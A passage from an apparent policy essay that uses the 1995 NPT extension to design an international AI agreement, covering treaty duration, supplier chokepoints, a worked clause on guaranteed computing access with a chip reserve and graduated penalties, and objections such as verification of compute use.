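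In theory, penalties should start small because members are more likely to carry them out. An automatic penalty can still punish a member that hasn't defaulted if the first reports are mistaken, so the board should have a few weeks to check them. Criticism alone did not prevent default on the 1995 promises, but nobody tried automatic penalties, so we don't know whether they would have worked.

### How long the restraint lasts

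The NPT's members lost their collective leverage when the treaty became permanent in 1995, but a renewal vote every 25 years would have come too late to enforce most of the promises. Scher and colleagues also choose unlimited duration for their proposed AI agreement. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or destroy its larger groups of chips, and the others could still attack it if it began dangerous work. These terms make the ban much harder to escape than the NPT, but they also prevent a member from using the threat of leaving to demand the benefits it was promised.

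Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limit. A test for when to relax it would be hard to verify if it captured the real danger, and companies would try to satisfy its wording rather than its purpose. A fixed end date is easier to verify, but developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend the last months preparing to race. Finke also suggests only four months' notice of withdrawal, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken. This would let members respond if an outside country started to catch up, but would give those who remained much less warning than under Scher and colleagues' draft.

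*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate how long a pause could last. In its main example, the follower is six months behind the leader when both countries stop improving their AI models. Their computing capacity continues to double every six months, so a country that cheated later could advance faster. A follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years later. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, and deterring a secret advance then requires more monitoring than the pause is worth to at least one of the countries.

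In Gan's scenario, which uses assumed values, halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. These figures are not forecasts, but they are a warning for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. That five-year pause is almost twice as long as cooperation lasts in the scenario with cheaper monitoring.

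Drafters could set different durations for different parts of the agreement. A ban on the most dangerous training would have no end date, while members would renegotiate the amount of computing access and a lower working limit every year. If they could not agree, the existing amount and limit would stay in place, so a deadlock would not end the agreement. Theory supports this division, but the 1995 record supports only the narrower point that members should not give up all their leverage before they receive what they were promised.

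### When an outsider blocks delivery

India, Pakistan and Israel were outside the treaty, so each could prevent its members from keeping a promise made in 1995 without breaking any promise of its own. An AI agreement would have similar weak points. According to Scher and colleagues, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the machines needed to print them.

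Their draft is meant to weaken outsiders by denying them chips, which does not help when the outsider supplies the chips. Taiwan's international status would complicate its membership, so they suggest a separate arrangement like the one that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

Drafters could require every important supplier to join before the agreement takes effect, but a similar rule has kept the nuclear test ban treaty from entering into force. They could also excuse a promisor whenever an outsider interferes, but that would give the promisor a reason to welcome interference. A better approach would be to promise benefits that the promisor can replace from another source, and to require it to pay for the replacement. The 1995 record supports this approach, because the promised Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons needed Israel's participation, which nothing could replace.

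An outsider could also threaten the agreement by building advanced AI itself. Treaty law accepts a fundamental change of circumstances as a reason to withdraw in rare cases, and Finke thinks an outsider's AI project is one of the likelier situations in which a member could claim such a change. Computing access would not compensate members for that danger, so the agreement needs a separate procedure for it.

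### A worked clause on computing access

Suppose the members ban every training run above 10²⁴ operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, and also accept a lower working limit of 10²³. In return, a state with large computing resources promises the others 800 million hours a year on chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 AI chip. About 91,000 such chips running all year would provide this. The state delivers 200 million hours each quarter through remote access to monitored data centres.

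The supplier also places a reserve of about 46,000 chips in data centres in other member countries. It can use them as long as it delivers in full. If it falls short, the agreement's technical staff give the recipients the missing time from the reserve, up to 400 million hours a year. Scher and colleagues mention a similar idea for a different purpose. Members would keep important AI equipment in third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner left the agreement.

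The figures in the table are illustrative. They are in millions of chip-hours a year and do not account for the short delay while staff confirm a shortfall.

| Case | Supplier delivers | Reserve provides | Members receive | What members may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full delivery | 800 | 0 | 800 | Nothing; both training limits continue |
| Half delivery, by the supplier's choice | 400 | 400 | 800 | Use the reserve; suspend the supplier's easy approval for new chips and its vote on sharing out access |
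| Delivery blocked by an outside state | 200 | 400 | 600 | Use the reserve; require the other 200 within six months; if it does not arrive, train up to 10²⁴ operations under monitoring |

If the supplier delivers half of what it promised, it saves 400 million hours and loses the same amount from its reserve. It also loses its privileges, so it has no reason to default. If it delivers nothing, it saves 800 million hours and loses 400 million, so the privileges must be worth more than 400 million hours to deter it. Doubling the reserve would remove that weakness, but the supplier would have to keep twice as much equipment abroad and replace it every few years.

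In the third case, the supplier had planned to use new chips from a country outside the agreement, and that country stopped exporting them. The supplier is not to blame, so it keeps its privileges. The recipients still get the reserve, because compensation depends on what they receive, regardless of fault. The supplier must find the missing 200 million hours on its other machines, even if its own companies have to wait.

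If the supplier stops delivering in full, the other members can use the higher training limit until full delivery resumes, while the supplier stays under the lower one. The higher limit would be useful even to a medium-sized country. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so 1,000 could do it in about 12 days.

The annual amount also needs regular adjustment. If the world's computing capacity doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, 800 million hours would fall to a sixteenth of its original share of that capacity after two years. The supplier could then meet its promise in full while delivering a much smaller share than the recipients had expected.

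Several warning signs could appear before a delivery failed. The supplier might ask to move deliveries to the end of the year, attach so many conditions that recipients left much of their access unused, or fail to replace aging chips in the reserve. A legislature that left the programme out of its budget would be an even clearer sign. Another sign would be if the supplier began to "recall" its promise in official statements instead of reaffirming it, as the drafters of the NPT's failed 2026 document did with the promises of 1995.

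The 1995 record supports three parts of this clause: the stated amount, the dates and the duty to replace blocked deliveries. The reserve and the graduated penalties rest on theory, and placing the chips in third countries rests only on an analogy with other kinds of security deposit.

### Objections to enforceable promises

The most practical objection is that powerful states would refuse. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he would encourage AI rather than rein it in. A government that does not want a limit is unlikely to offer other countries incentives to accept one.

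Other politicians are more interested in restraint. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligence. Later that September, American lawmakers including Bernie Sanders presented a bill for a permanent ban and a new government department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). These are national measures, so they contain no promises to other countries. But in *Statement*, written for the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls by world leaders at the United Nations for pacing, coordination and "capacity-building". Capacity-building usually means help for countries with few resources, which is close to a side promise.

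Demanding too much is riskier now than it was in 1995. The NPT would probably have continued if the conference had failed, whereas a failed AI negotiation would leave no limit at all. Drafters should therefore make a small part of the package enforceable before asking for more. The 1995 record gives some support for this approach. Graham believed that Washington could have given legally binding security assurances, but other governments accepted less.

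Scher and colleagues also sketch one hypothetical path to their agreement, in which governments make declarations and exchange information before they accept a ban. A supplier could provide small amounts of computing access at that early stage, so that the others would have evidence of its reliability before they gave anything up. Theory supports this, as long as the early deliveries are large enough to be a real sacrifice for the supplier.

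A second objection is that suspending restraint could be disastrous. A member can resume inspections after a dispute, but nobody can reliably recall a dangerous model once copies have spread. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if such models existed, governments would have to monitor the computers running them, including small groups of chips, as well as those used for training. Containment might be prohibitively difficult.

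Iran's nuclear programme shows how suspension can escalate. Wasil and colleagues describe how Iran at first kept complying after the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement and restored sanctions, then reduced its compliance as the sanctions grew heavier. Each reduction gave Iran more bargaining power but also made the dispute more dangerous for everyone, including Iran.

The worked clause limits this risk by never allowing training above 10²⁴ operations. But the tenfold increase from the lower limit equals about two years of algorithmic progress at the rate Scher and colleagues cite. They chose 10²⁴ based on mid-2025 algorithms, so it may already be too high. If the technical staff cannot show that the higher limit is safe, the members should remove this penalty and ask for a larger reserve. Theory and the nuclear analogy both support keeping the most dangerous training outside any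 system of penalties.

Computing access could also help recipients break the limit they accepted in exchange for it. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing capacity as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The 800 million chip-hours in the worked clause would not give a country as much capacity as the leader, but they would be enough for more than 2,800 training runs of 10²⁴ operations, at about 280,000 chip-hours each.

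A single prohibited run would therefore use about 0.035 per cent of the annual access. Inspectors couldn't detect so small a share by counting hours, so they would have to check what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues suggest slowing the connections between chips, which interferes with training more than with running a finished model, and repeating some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Recipients could use the access only to run models that the technical staff had approved.

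These restrictions would make the access less valuable, particularly to countries that wanted to build their own models. Some might see them as another way to keep the leaders ahead. If inspectors could not reliably distinguish running a model from training one, the supplier should offer finished services or money instead. This recommendation is based on theory, since none of the 1995 disarmament promises would have given recipients something they could use to break the treaty.
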